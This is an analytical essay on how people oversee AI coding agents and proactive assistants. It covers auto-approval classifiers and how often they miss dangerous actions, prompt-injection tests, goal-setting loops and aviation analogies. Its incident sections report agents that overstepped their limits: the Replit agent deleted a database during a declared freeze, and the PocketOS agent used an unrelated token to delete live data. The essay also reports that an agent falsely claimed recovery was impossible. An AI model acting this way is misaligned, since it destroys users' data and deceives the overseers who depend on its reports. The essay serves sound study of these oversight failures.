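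Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
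| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half of Claude's stops concerned the approach or the request, which belong to the monitoring and targeting layers. So an agent's question can involve a person in a layer that a permission prompt doesn't reach. Anthropic adds that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

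The same numbers also fit a more worrying explanation, that people supervise less. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but on auto-approve they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. The interruption rate would rise as users switched to auto-approve, even if they paid no more attention than before. Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share holds for experienced users, they did so in roughly 3% of turns. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* hardly watched their agents during a run.

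Anthropic acknowledges some of the study's weaknesses. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users who never opened the settings counted as approving each action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The measure of human involvement on the public interface is an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

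Some of the rise with experience may also reflect who stays rather than how people change. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such users probably differed from the rest on their first day.

I think the data show that people have moved away from approving actions, but not how well the monitoring that replaced approval works. To judge that, we would need to know how often a person who lets the agent run notices a harmful action in time to stop it, which Anthropic did not measure in February or August. Interrupting also works better for some errors than others. A person can stop an agent that has spent an hour working in the wrong direction, but a deletion takes effect before anyone can interrupt it.

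Newer figures are hard to compare with these because the product has changed. In August, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode, which approves actions automatically, the default for its individual and team plans, and later versions made it the default for every plan. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so it may no longer ask questions as often as it did in February.

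### Letting a model approve

In auto mode, reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead immediately, and nearly everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the classifier reasons about the case before it decides.

Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results of its tools because hostile instructions usually arrive there. As a result, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a name or a number. Cursor, by contrast, lets its classifier open files in the project because, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a command that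 runs a script reveals little about the script.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and looks for another way. Claude Code returns to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. So the classifier approves or blocks actions at the tracking layer, the agent responds to blocks at the regulating layer, and the person learns of a block only if the agent gets stuck or asks.

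OpenAI's reviewer for Codex works in a similar way, but it checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. At Cursor, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption.

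The makers have also published how often their reviewers miss something.

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of Claude overstepping inside Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Invented cases of overstepping, for OpenAI's reviewer | 9.7% |

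The real cases are the most informative set but also the smallest, with only 52 actions. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, so the underlying miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 30%. Anthropic ran that test with an older classifier model and did not repeat the figure in August. The misses also result partly from a choice to block fewer legitimate actions. The reasoning stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

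In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. A request to tidy up a piece of work can sound like permission to delete its history, but the user hasn't agreed to that. The classifier checks single actions, while this mistake is about the user's goal and its limits. Human approvers face the same difficulty, although they know what they meant by the request.

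In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so keeping them as a second check would have added almost nothing. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

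The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant clicking, but worries more about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic reported that none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, in tests by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. But with the permission checks off, the models still resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

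Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any classifier could catch an ordinary-looking setup instruction that leads to malicious software. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. The newsletter Resilient Cyber replies that many users would otherwise run agents with no checks at all, and that badly configured sandboxes leak too. It recommends using both, which seems right because they fail in different ways. A sandbox restricts an agent however persuasive an instruction is, and a classifier can flag harmful actions inside the sandbox. OpenAI's reviewer can't do this because it never sees what happens there. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer can't protect against a model that hides its intentions.

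### Standing rules for purchases and messages

Most of this evidence concerns programmers, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven of the assistant's eighteen actions were necessary for the task. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond it.

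One group had to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table shows what share of the prompts for unrequested actions people approved.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
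|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The automatic reviewer worked well as a filter, referring all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people then approved nearly half of them. Anthropic's classifier avoids asking the user by sending a refusal back to the agent.

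The group with rules did worst, largely because they rarely used the rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action. That doesn't explain why they then approved more. The difference also doesn't arise because the strictest people chose "never" and so faced no prompts. Even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of the unrequested actions went through, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Yan added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, which is another reason for caution about the size of the difference.

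Participants in all three groups rated their own control highly, and the ratings didn't reflect the difference in what they let through. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. In that case, the approval changes the goal, and the agent suggested the change by trying to buy the insurance.

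## Who sets the goals

A permission prompt can change a goal midway, as with the travel insurance, but people set most goals earlier, in writing. They tell the agent what they want, what it must leave alone and how to recognise a finished result, and the agent works out anything they don't specify.

### What people write down

People state goals in several forms, which differ in what they settle and how long they stay in force.

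| Form | What it settles | Example from the invoice bug | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The result someone wants | Correct the monthly totals | One task |
| Constraint | What the agent must not change or do | Leave the stored invoices alone | One task, or longer as a rule in the settings |
| Success criteria | When the work counts as finished | An invoice dated 30 April counts towards April | One task, or every task of that kind |
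| Specification | How the software should behave in detail | How the program treats time zones and credit notes | Until someone revises it |
| Standing instruction file | Conventions for the whole project | Run all tests, never edit financial records directly | Every session |

A standing instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in the project folder for agents to read. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 2,853 open-source projects in which developers overwhelmingly adopted such files and rarely used mechanisms that run as code. Evidence that the files help is mixed. One study it cites linked an AGENTS.md file to shorter runs and less model output, while another found no gain in task success and more than 20% higher cost. Preventing rare, expensive mistakes is one good reason to write such a file, but average success rates can't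 show how often it does so.

A person can write success criteria as a procedure for the agent to follow. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from the Claude Code team, gives an example for changes to a web page. The agent must open the edited page, click the new control, compare screenshots from before and after, and check that the browser reports no new errors. If any step fails, the agent fixes the problem and starts again from the first step. The person sets the criteria once, on the targeting layer, and the agent can then check its work against them on the monitoring layer.

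Much of what people want is never written in a file. Lulla and colleagues mention the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's term "intent debt", meaning the unrecorded goals and reasons that developers and agents need in order to change a system safely. For example, a firm may leave old invoices untouched because its auditors hold copies. If only one accountant remembers this, neither the new developer nor the agent will take it into account.

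### Errors that show late

Targeting is mostly feedforward control, since people set goals by predicting what they will want when the work is finished. A mistyped command returns an error within seconds, but a wrong goal may not produce one, because the lower layers check the work against that same goal. The tests can pass and the plan can finish, and the mistake appears only when somebody uses the result.

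The engineer Addy Osmani describes a near miss of this kind in *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026). To find out what users might be missing, Osmani had an agent study competing products and prepare code changes that would close some of the gaps. Osmani read the research, only glanced at the code and almost published some of the changes, coming "close to delegating the judgment as well". On a closer look, Osmani saw that they would have made the product much more complicated for little benefit. The agent had done roughly what Osmani asked, but Osmani hadn't specified whether simplicity mattered more than matching the competition.

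The later the feedback comes, the more work the agent bases on a wrong goal. A developer who reads the result after a minute loses a minute of work, but if the agent works through the night, or a schedule starts it again every morning, the same wrong goal can shape dozens of changes before anyone notices.

### What the agent fills in

A short request leaves sub-goals, priorities and limits open, and the agent has to settle them to finish. "Order a toner cartridge" doesn't specify whether a cheaper compatible brand will do, whether a large cartridge is better value than a small one, or whether the order must arrive by Friday. In Osmani's web development example, an agent may judge a page fast enough because it measured its speed on a desktop computer, while the developer cares about phones.

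Agents often don't notice such gaps. Sun and colleagues told models to look for them, and the models still did poorly. An agent fixing a bug has no such instruction, so it probably notices fewer.

Small gaps in a request add up, just as errors in single steps do. If a request has eight independent gaps and the agent fills each one correctly nine times in ten, it gets all eight right only about 43% of the time. A reviewer then has to find any wrong guesses, usually without a list of what the agent guessed.

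An agent that does notice a gap can either ask or guess. Asking is the better choice when

*p* × *R* > *Q*

where *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *R* is the cost of a wrong guess and *Q* is the cost of the question. Suppose the agent would be wrong about the delivery charge one time in five, and a wrong guess costs the manager an hour of emails and returns. Guessing then costs 12 minutes on average, so a question that takes one minute to answer is well worth it. If the manager has gone home and the order must wait until morning, the question may cost more than the guess.

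Makers choose different points on this scale. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work that often asks follow-up questions on non-trivial tasks before it acts, while Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to keep going. OpenAI's help pages for ChatGPT agent instead put the burden on users, telling them to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." OpenAI lists this advice under data safety, and a request that broad makes it hard to tell which actions fall outside the task.

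It is riskier for an agent to fill in missing limits than missing details. In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority drift" for an agent that treats a broad objective as permission to expand its scope, for example by changing another worker's code or touching the live product. They list it among the failures that recurred in their own long-running software work, but don't give a count. The agent may have exactly the goal the person set, but assume it permits more than the person intended.

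### Goals and limits that slip during long work

A well-stated goal can also stop guiding an agent as the work goes on. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* kept following an old budget rule, and a harness can drop a restriction when it summarises. Even a restriction that remains in the text may have less effect, since models attend least to material deep in a long context, according to research that Macedo cites. These failures look alike from outside, but the *OSWorld 2.0* agents followed an outdated goal, while in the other cases the agent lost track of a current one.

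One remedy is to have the agent reread the goal. In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley published a technique named after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. A short script repeatedly starts a coding agent with the same written prompt and an empty context, while progress accumulates in files. Every pass begins with the full goal, but the agent loses anything that earlier passes didn't write down, and any mistake in the prompt recurs with every restart.

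Pang and colleagues tie each approval to one exact version of the work. Their company makes MewDesign, a commercial AI design product, and runs five agent loops with separate duties. The loop that plans a change can't approve its own plan, and the loop that writes the code may implement only the approved plan. A person approves one version of the plan, then one version of the code for testing, and people control the release to customers. If anyone changes the code after approval, the approval lapses. The loops must stop when context is missing or the intent is unclear.

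The audit covers 50 records from 26 work items. Five proposed changes reached the stage where a person authorises an exact version for testing. Three of them went on to a test release, and two stopped before the code was merged into the test branch. In one episode, new code invalidated an earlier approval, and the system refused to reuse the old test results. This is a company's account of its own system, with no comparison group, and the company enforces some of the prohibitions only through written instructions to the agents. But the design addresses a weakness of feedforward control, which is that a person's decision about goals is based on a particular state of the work and needs renewing when that state changes.

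### Four steps of handing over

So far a person has written each request. In June 2026 practitioners began to discuss "loop engineering", in which a person builds an outer loop (a schedule, event or stop condition) that restarts the agent without a new prompt. Osmani's *loop engineering* defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in an interview that Lulla and colleagues quote, "My job is to write loops".

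Some engineers replied that a loop is "a renamed cron job", after the decades-old Unix program that runs commands on a schedule. Under Macedo's test, a setup is a loop if the result of one run changes what the next run does. Otherwise, it is a scheduled command.

The Claude Code team distinguishes four kinds of loop by what the person hands over. The last column places each on the ECOM layers.

| Kind of loop | What starts it | What ends it | What the person hands over | Control that moves to the machine |
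|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A prompt | The agent judges that it has finished or needs more information | The check | Part of monitoring |
| Goal-based | A prompt | A stated condition holds, or the agent reaches a limit on attempts | The stop condition | The monitoring decision that the work is complete |
| Time-based | A time interval | Someone cancels it, or the work is complete | The trigger | The targeting decision that the task is worth doing now |
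| Proactive | An event or schedule | Each task ends when it meets its goal, and the routine runs until someone turns it off | The prompt | The targeting decision about which task to do |

In turn-based work, the person delegates only part of the checking to the agent. In Anthropic's example, Claude adds a "like" button to a page, runs the tests and returns the result when it believes the button works. The person then tries the button and writes the next prompt. Lulla and colleagues report that in Osmani's later summary of the same scheme, the developer still reviews every turn. The person keeps control of the goals and can correct them each time the agent stops.

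"Handing over the stop condition" sounds as if the agent decided what counts as finished. In fact the person writes the condition and the machine applies it. With Claude Code's goal command, a second model compares the state of the work with the condition whenever Claude tries to stop, and sends it back to work until the condition holds or Claude has used up its attempts. Osmani offers a model goal for speeding up a web page:

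- The page must score at least 92 on a standard performance test and show its main content in under 1.8 seconds.
- The test tool's own output must show both figures.
- The agent must not change the interface that other code relies on.
- Each attempt must improve at least one figure, and the agent gives up after two attempts without improvement, or after ten in all.

This sets the target in far more detail than most chat messages do, with a goal, criteria, a constraint and two ways of ending without success. Handing over the stop condition can therefore make people state their goals more fully.

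It also makes their omissions more harmful. Osmani explains that the second model only checks the transcript to see whether the agent has met the stated rules, not whether the work is good. Presumably the model goal asks for the tool's output because the agent's own assurance would also appear in the transcript. André Lindenberg, a practitioner quoted by Lulla and colleagues, warns that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote". For the invoice bug, the condition would have to cover the stored invoices as well as the totals, for example by requiring a comparison with yesterday's backup to show that the invoices have not changed.

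Some goals can't be put in this form. Osmani's example is "keep going until this UI design is good", which doesn't specify who should find it good or how to measure that. Macedo's example is a Nobel-worthy novel. Other goals fall between these and a passing test, and a model judges whether they are met using written criteria. In Macedo's collection of fifty public loops, 22% rely mainly on this kind of judgement, so their goals depend partly on the model's taste.

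When developers type a request, they also decide, hardly noticing it, that the task is worth doing now. With a time-based loop, they make that decision once for every run. Claude Code can, for instance, check a proposed code change every five minutes, respond to reviewers' comments and repair failed builds, without the developer deciding each time whether another run is worthwhile.

This works well when people have already ranked their priorities in a rule. Osmani maintains an open-source project that at its peak received 80 or 90 proposed changes a day. Its guidelines exclude translations, because the maintainers can't look after text in languages they don't speak. A scheduled agent can close translation proposals without judging whether they matter.

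In a proactive loop, people no longer write the individual requests. Anthropic's example runs every hour in auto mode, looks for bug reports in a feedback channel and continues until it has triaged, acted on and answered every one. For each bug, several agents try three solutions in parallel and another agent judges them. The developer sets the standing goal of turning reports into fixes, and whoever posts in the channel supplies the tasks.

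The example leaves much of the targeting unassigned. One customer may report as a bug behaviour that another depends on, and the instruction to act on every report gives no way to choose between them. With nobody present to answer questions, the agent will tend to guess. Someone who works this way is outside Morris's how loop, but has also handed part of the why loop to the agent.

### How common outer loops are

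Lulla and colleagues searched 36,710 open-source software projects for such loops in August 2026. After they removed duplicates and projects that had disappeared, 36,487 remained. They looked for files that start a coding agent on a schedule or in response to an event, and for commit histories that suggested an agent was writing to its own files. They excluded workflows that a person has to start each time. They inspected the 256 projects that were left and confirmed that a loop had run in 217 of them, or 0.59% of the 36,487.

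The true share is probably higher. A loop that runs on a developer's own computer leaves no trace in a public project, and the researchers didn't check a sample of the projects their search didn't return. A model also proposed the labels, and the researcher who approved them had read its judgements first.

| What started most of the loop's runs | Projects |
|---|---|
| Events in the project, mostly a proposed code change that needed review | 180 |
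| A schedule | 21 |
| Both | 15 |
| An event or schedule until the workflow broke | 1 |

Most of these loops are modest. For example, an agent that reviews every proposed change does a fixed job, following instructions a person wrote. Each proposed change determines when the agent works and what it reviews, but the agent doesn't choose its own task. On the four-step scheme, most of the 217 projects seem to have handed over the trigger and kept the prompt, although Lulla and colleagues did not classify them this way. Goals were often implicit. The model that read the files recorded a goal or stop condition in 55 of the 256 inspected projects and a limit on spending or turns in 101.

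The researchers also reviewed eleven blog posts, newsletters, guides and other practitioner sources on loop engineering. The sources agree on the parts a good loop needs, including a stop condition, an independent check, a budget and points where the agent must turn to a person. Much of this agreement comes from Osmani's posts, which several of the others build on, so the sources are not eleven independent opinions.

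None of the eleven sources provides systematic evidence that loops bring the benefits people attribute to them. The payment company Stripe reports about 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, and Osmani relays that Mozilla used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month. Lulla and colleagues know of no published study or dataset behind either number. The reports of failures are also anecdotal, such as one of a loop that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. Lulla and colleagues plan an experiment that will compare agents with and without an explicit goal on the same tasks. Until such results exist, there is evidence that people use outer loops but not that handing over the trigger or the prompt improves their work.

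### Agents that start tasks unasked

Consumer products have gone further than most open-source projects. OpenAI launched Dots, always-on assistants with their own computer, in September 2026. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI first offered them only to Pro subscribers, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". A dot may notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It may also see that a television its user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, request a refund.

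Meta's Muse is a similar assistant. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and recalling friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. It keeps working on longer tasks after people close the app.

In the television example, the agent does the first part of the targeting. It picks the refund from everything it could have worked on and decides that $300 is worth the user's attention. The user still makes a real decision by saying yes or no, and many people would be glad of the money. But the user decides only after the agent has framed the goal, and has no say over anything the agent noticed but didn't raise.

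Both companies let people set a good deal.

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The user gives goals and can change direction during the work | The user shares goals, and Muse helps turn them into a plan |
| Access | The apps the user connects | The apps the user connects, with separate rights to read and to send email |
| Freedom to act | The user defines what a dot may do alone and can add custom rules | The user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period |
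| Check before acting | A separate check, and the user's approval for purchases in ChatGPT | A separate agent called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or asks the user |
| Following the work | The user can review work and give feedback | A record of everything Muse has done and plans to do |
| Switching off | The user can pause the dot at any time | The user can disconnect a service at any time and tell Muse to forget things |

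The information on Dots comes from OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, *Getting started with your dot* and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and from Ortiz's report. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds information on Muse's finer permissions and the role of Sentinel.

Most of these settings control which tools the agent may use and which actions it may take, and have much less to do with which goals it should pursue. A user can stop Muse from sending email, but Meta's announcement mentions no way to turn off only unprompted suggestions. Disconnecting the inbox would end suggestions based on email, but it would also end the help with email that the user had asked for. Pausing a dot would cut off even more help.

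Muse's record of planned actions is the most useful of these features for someone who wants to keep control of the goals, because it shows what Muse plans to do before it acts. Its value depends on people reading it. Meta's executives told Axios that they had approval fatigue in mind, so Muse lets authorised, low-risk tasks go ahead and asks about sensitive ones.

Proactive agents also make overreach harder to define. Yan could compare each action with an assigned task, but that comparison no longer separates welcome initiative from intrusion when an assistant's job is to start tasks nobody assigned. The remaining standards are the user's broader purposes, which few people have written down, and the limits in the settings.

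### What still belongs to people

Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, argues that people should remain the ones who choose what is worth doing, set the constraints, judge whether the evidence is good enough, and answer for the result. Osmani's reason is that agents can choose, route and merge work within a policy but "cannot inherit the consequences". This argument about responsibility gives people a reason to keep these decisions, but it doesn't ensure that they will. How far they do differs between choosing purposes, ranking them and ending the work.

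People still choose the standing purposes. Each of the four kinds of loop begins with someone who wanted a result, and a dot or Muse works from what its user has shared and connected. But the individual goals under those purposes increasingly come from a customer's bug report, a timer or the agent's own search for something useful to do.

Ranking is the part of goal-setting that people lose most easily, because they give it up by saying nothing. Osmani kept it for translations by writing a rule, but lost it for a while for the competitors' features. The Codex agent left the ranking to its user by asking them to choose between accuracy and recall, but an unattended agent would have had to choose for itself or wait. A person who wants to keep the ranking therefore has to write it down in advance or be available when the agent asks.

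A stop condition ends a single run of a loop. Macedo found that 74% of the fifty public loops name the ways in which a run can end, such as success, nothing to do, or being stuck. Ending the loop itself is usually up to a person. The makers provide a way to turn loops off, and the owners of 12 of the 217 projects had disabled every workflow that started theirs. But there is little sign when a loop no longer serves its purpose. In one project that Lulla and colleagues inspected, an automatic routine for sorting bug reports had started 6,290 times, and none of the runs they checked had reached the agent.

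Claude Code already partly addresses this, because its recurring loops expire after seven days unless someone sets them up again or moves them to the cloud schedule. This reverses the usual default, so the person has to decide to continue the work, which is easier to remember than deciding to stop it.

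## Evidence from experiments and incidents on the links between layers

A loop that keeps starting long after anyone needs its work is a mild case of actions no longer serving goals. Hollnagel's model predicts worse problems when goals and plans stop reaching the lower layers, or when feedback stops reaching the upper ones. The most direct evidence comes from aviation, where researchers have classified people's work by layer. Accounts of agents that deleted live databases allow a rougher analysis of the same kind, and a few experiments have varied how much people take part in an agent's work.

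### Airline crews in a flight simulator

Woltjer and colleagues recorded professional airline crews, mostly a captain and a first officer from the same airline, as they handled emergencies in a full-flight simulator. The data cover twelve crews in a simulated Boeing 747 and ten in a simulated Airbus A330. The researchers assigned what the crews said and did to ECOM's layers. Separately, three industry experts scored each crew by the share of desirable actions it carried out, such as reducing thrust on a damaged engine.

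The 747 crews were near the end of a long flight when a shift in the wind forced them to abandon the landing. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they set. As they climbed away, a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two more, which surged and stalled until the crews reduced thrust. The crews had to stabilise the engines and prepare a second approach at about the same time.

| Crew | How it handled the engines | Score | How it handled the second approach | Score |
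|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Evaluated, acted, evaluated again, recapped | 71% | Double-checked, and carried decisions through the layers | 75% |
| 10 | Identified the problem, acted, evaluated | 57% | Took time to evaluate and assess the risks | 75% |
| 8 | Acted quickly with little discussion | 57% | Discussed the options, then decided fast | 50% |
| 11 | Discussed and acted out of step | 29% | Bought time and planned further ahead | 75% |
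| 5 | Discussed without acting | 29% | Assessed the situation and considered alternatives | 38% |
| 4 | Evaluated and ranked the actions | 43% | Aimed to land, with no discussion | 0% |
| 12 | Acted at once with little evaluation | 14% | Acted without evaluating first | 13% |

In the higher-scoring crews, information moved between the layers often and regularly. A procedure or checklist typically prompted a decision at the monitoring layer, the crew discussed how to carry it out, and one of the pilots acted. The resulting instrument readings went back up to the higher layers and could change the route or the choice of runway. These crews also tended to give themselves more time before deciding.

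Crew 5 talked about the engines until too little time remained to act, so its evaluation never reached the lower layers. Crew 12 instead turned towards the runway early, lost the time it needed, and then acted on habit. Crew 8 also acted quickly with little discussion, but it scored as well on the engines as crew 10. Crew 11 scored 29% on one task and 75% on the other, so the scores don't simply separate good crews from bad ones.

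In the second experiment, an Airbus leaving Amsterdam developed an engine oil problem, and then lightning made its automatic thrust control unreliable. A storm was approaching Amsterdam and Brussels had better weather, but landing at Amsterdam suited the airline's operations. Experts scored nine crews on six actions that showed anticipation, such as collecting weather reports from other airports. The four crews that took at least four of these actions landed at Brussels. The other five headed for Amsterdam, and one of them diverted to Brussels after two attempts to land.

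Some of the lower-scoring crews got stuck in short-term planning. They dealt with the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the storm surprised them. Others chose Amsterdam quickly without considering alternatives. In the five minutes before crews decided where to land, actions made up 38% of recorded activity for those that landed at Amsterdam and 12% for those that landed at Brussels.

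These numbers are small, and Woltjer and colleagues ran no statistical tests. For the 747, they analysed nine of the twelve crews in detail, picked from the top and bottom of the scores, which makes any pattern look stronger. In the Airbus experiment, "do not land at Amsterdam" was one of the six scored actions, so part of the link between a high score and Brussels comes from the scoring itself. The counts per layer also fit the conclusion only loosely. The four higher-scoring crews set or revised goals about 22 times for every 100 planning activities, and the other five about 13 times. But two of the lower-scoring crews had a higher ratio than three of the higher-scoring ones.

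These findings apply to software agents only by analogy. An autopilot holds a heading that a pilot chose, whereas a coding agent also drafts the plan. Pilots stay in the cockpit and read instruments whose readings don't come from the autopilot, while a developer may be elsewhere and rely on the agent's own report. The scores therefore don't transfer to agents, but the three weak patterns (discussing without acting, acting without evaluating and planning only the next few minutes) are still worth looking for when an agent's session goes wrong.

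### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a web platform where an agent builds and runs applications from a user's chat messages. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application there when the agent deleted the application's database. According to SaaStr, the deleted data covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters.

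| Layer | Who held it | What reached Lemkin, and when | Which link failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Lemkin, who set the goal and the freeze | Signs during the freeze that the agent was still changing code | The freeze existed only as text, and no setting could enforce it |
| Monitoring | Mostly the agent, since Replit had no planning-only mode | After the deletion, a false statement that recovery was impossible | The report to Lemkin was wrong about the state of the system |
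| Regulating | The agent, which answered empty query results with destructive commands | Nothing before the commands ran | The agent didn't bring the odd result to Lemkin |
| Tracking | The agent | The loss, after it had happened | The same database served development and live use |

SaaStr's account lists the shared database first among the causes and adds that the company had never imagined such an arrangement. The agent falsely claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, a claim that could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also covered database changes. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got the data back. The records were real, but the product was a demonstration, according to heise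 online's *Artificial intelligence* report, which adds that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

Replit's changes included separate databases for development and live use, a planning-only mode, easier restoration, and agent access to Replit's documentation. SaaStr doubts that any of these changes would enforce a freeze.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On 26 February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The work relied on Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Claude advised keeping the new site separate from the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata, gives an hour-by-hour account.

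The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, asked why, and cancelled the operation. Supervision worked as intended here because feedback from the bottom layer led Grigorev to revise the plan in time.

Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder for it to compare against. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one describing the live course platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent continue.

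| Layer | Who held it | What reached Grigorev, and when | Which link failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Grigorev, who wanted only the duplicates deleted | The agent's advice to separate the projects, before the work began | The limit to duplicates was missing from the final command |
| Monitoring | Grigorev and the agent | The list of new resources, in time to cancel, and later a report that the agent had found the duplicates | Grigorev didn't notice that the state file had changed |
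| Regulating | The agent, which switched to a broader method | The new method and the reason for it, before the command ran | The reason no longer held once the old state file was in place |
| Tracking | The agent | An outage, when Grigorev opened the course site | Nobody read a list of what the command would remove |

The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) names a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause, but Grigorev had caught that mistake. The loss also required swapping the state file and switching to a command that would act on everything listed in it.

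Grigorev accepts the blame for delegating Terraform's planning, applying and destroying steps. Claude may no longer run Terraform commands. Grigorev now reads each plan and runs the commands personally, taking back the tracking layer and much of the regulating layer for this kind of work.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

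| Layer | Who held it | What reached Crane, and when | Which link failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | PocketOS, with a staging task and written rules against destructive commands | Nothing during the run | The limit to staging didn't apply to the agent's access |
| Monitoring | The agent, which added a deletion to the work | Nothing | The agent didn't ask when the task stopped going to plan |
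| Regulating | The agent, which found an access token in an unrelated file | Nothing | The agent didn't check which environment the volume belonged to |
| Tracking | The agent, through Railway's programming interface | The loss, within about ten minutes | Railway's interface deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation or undo |

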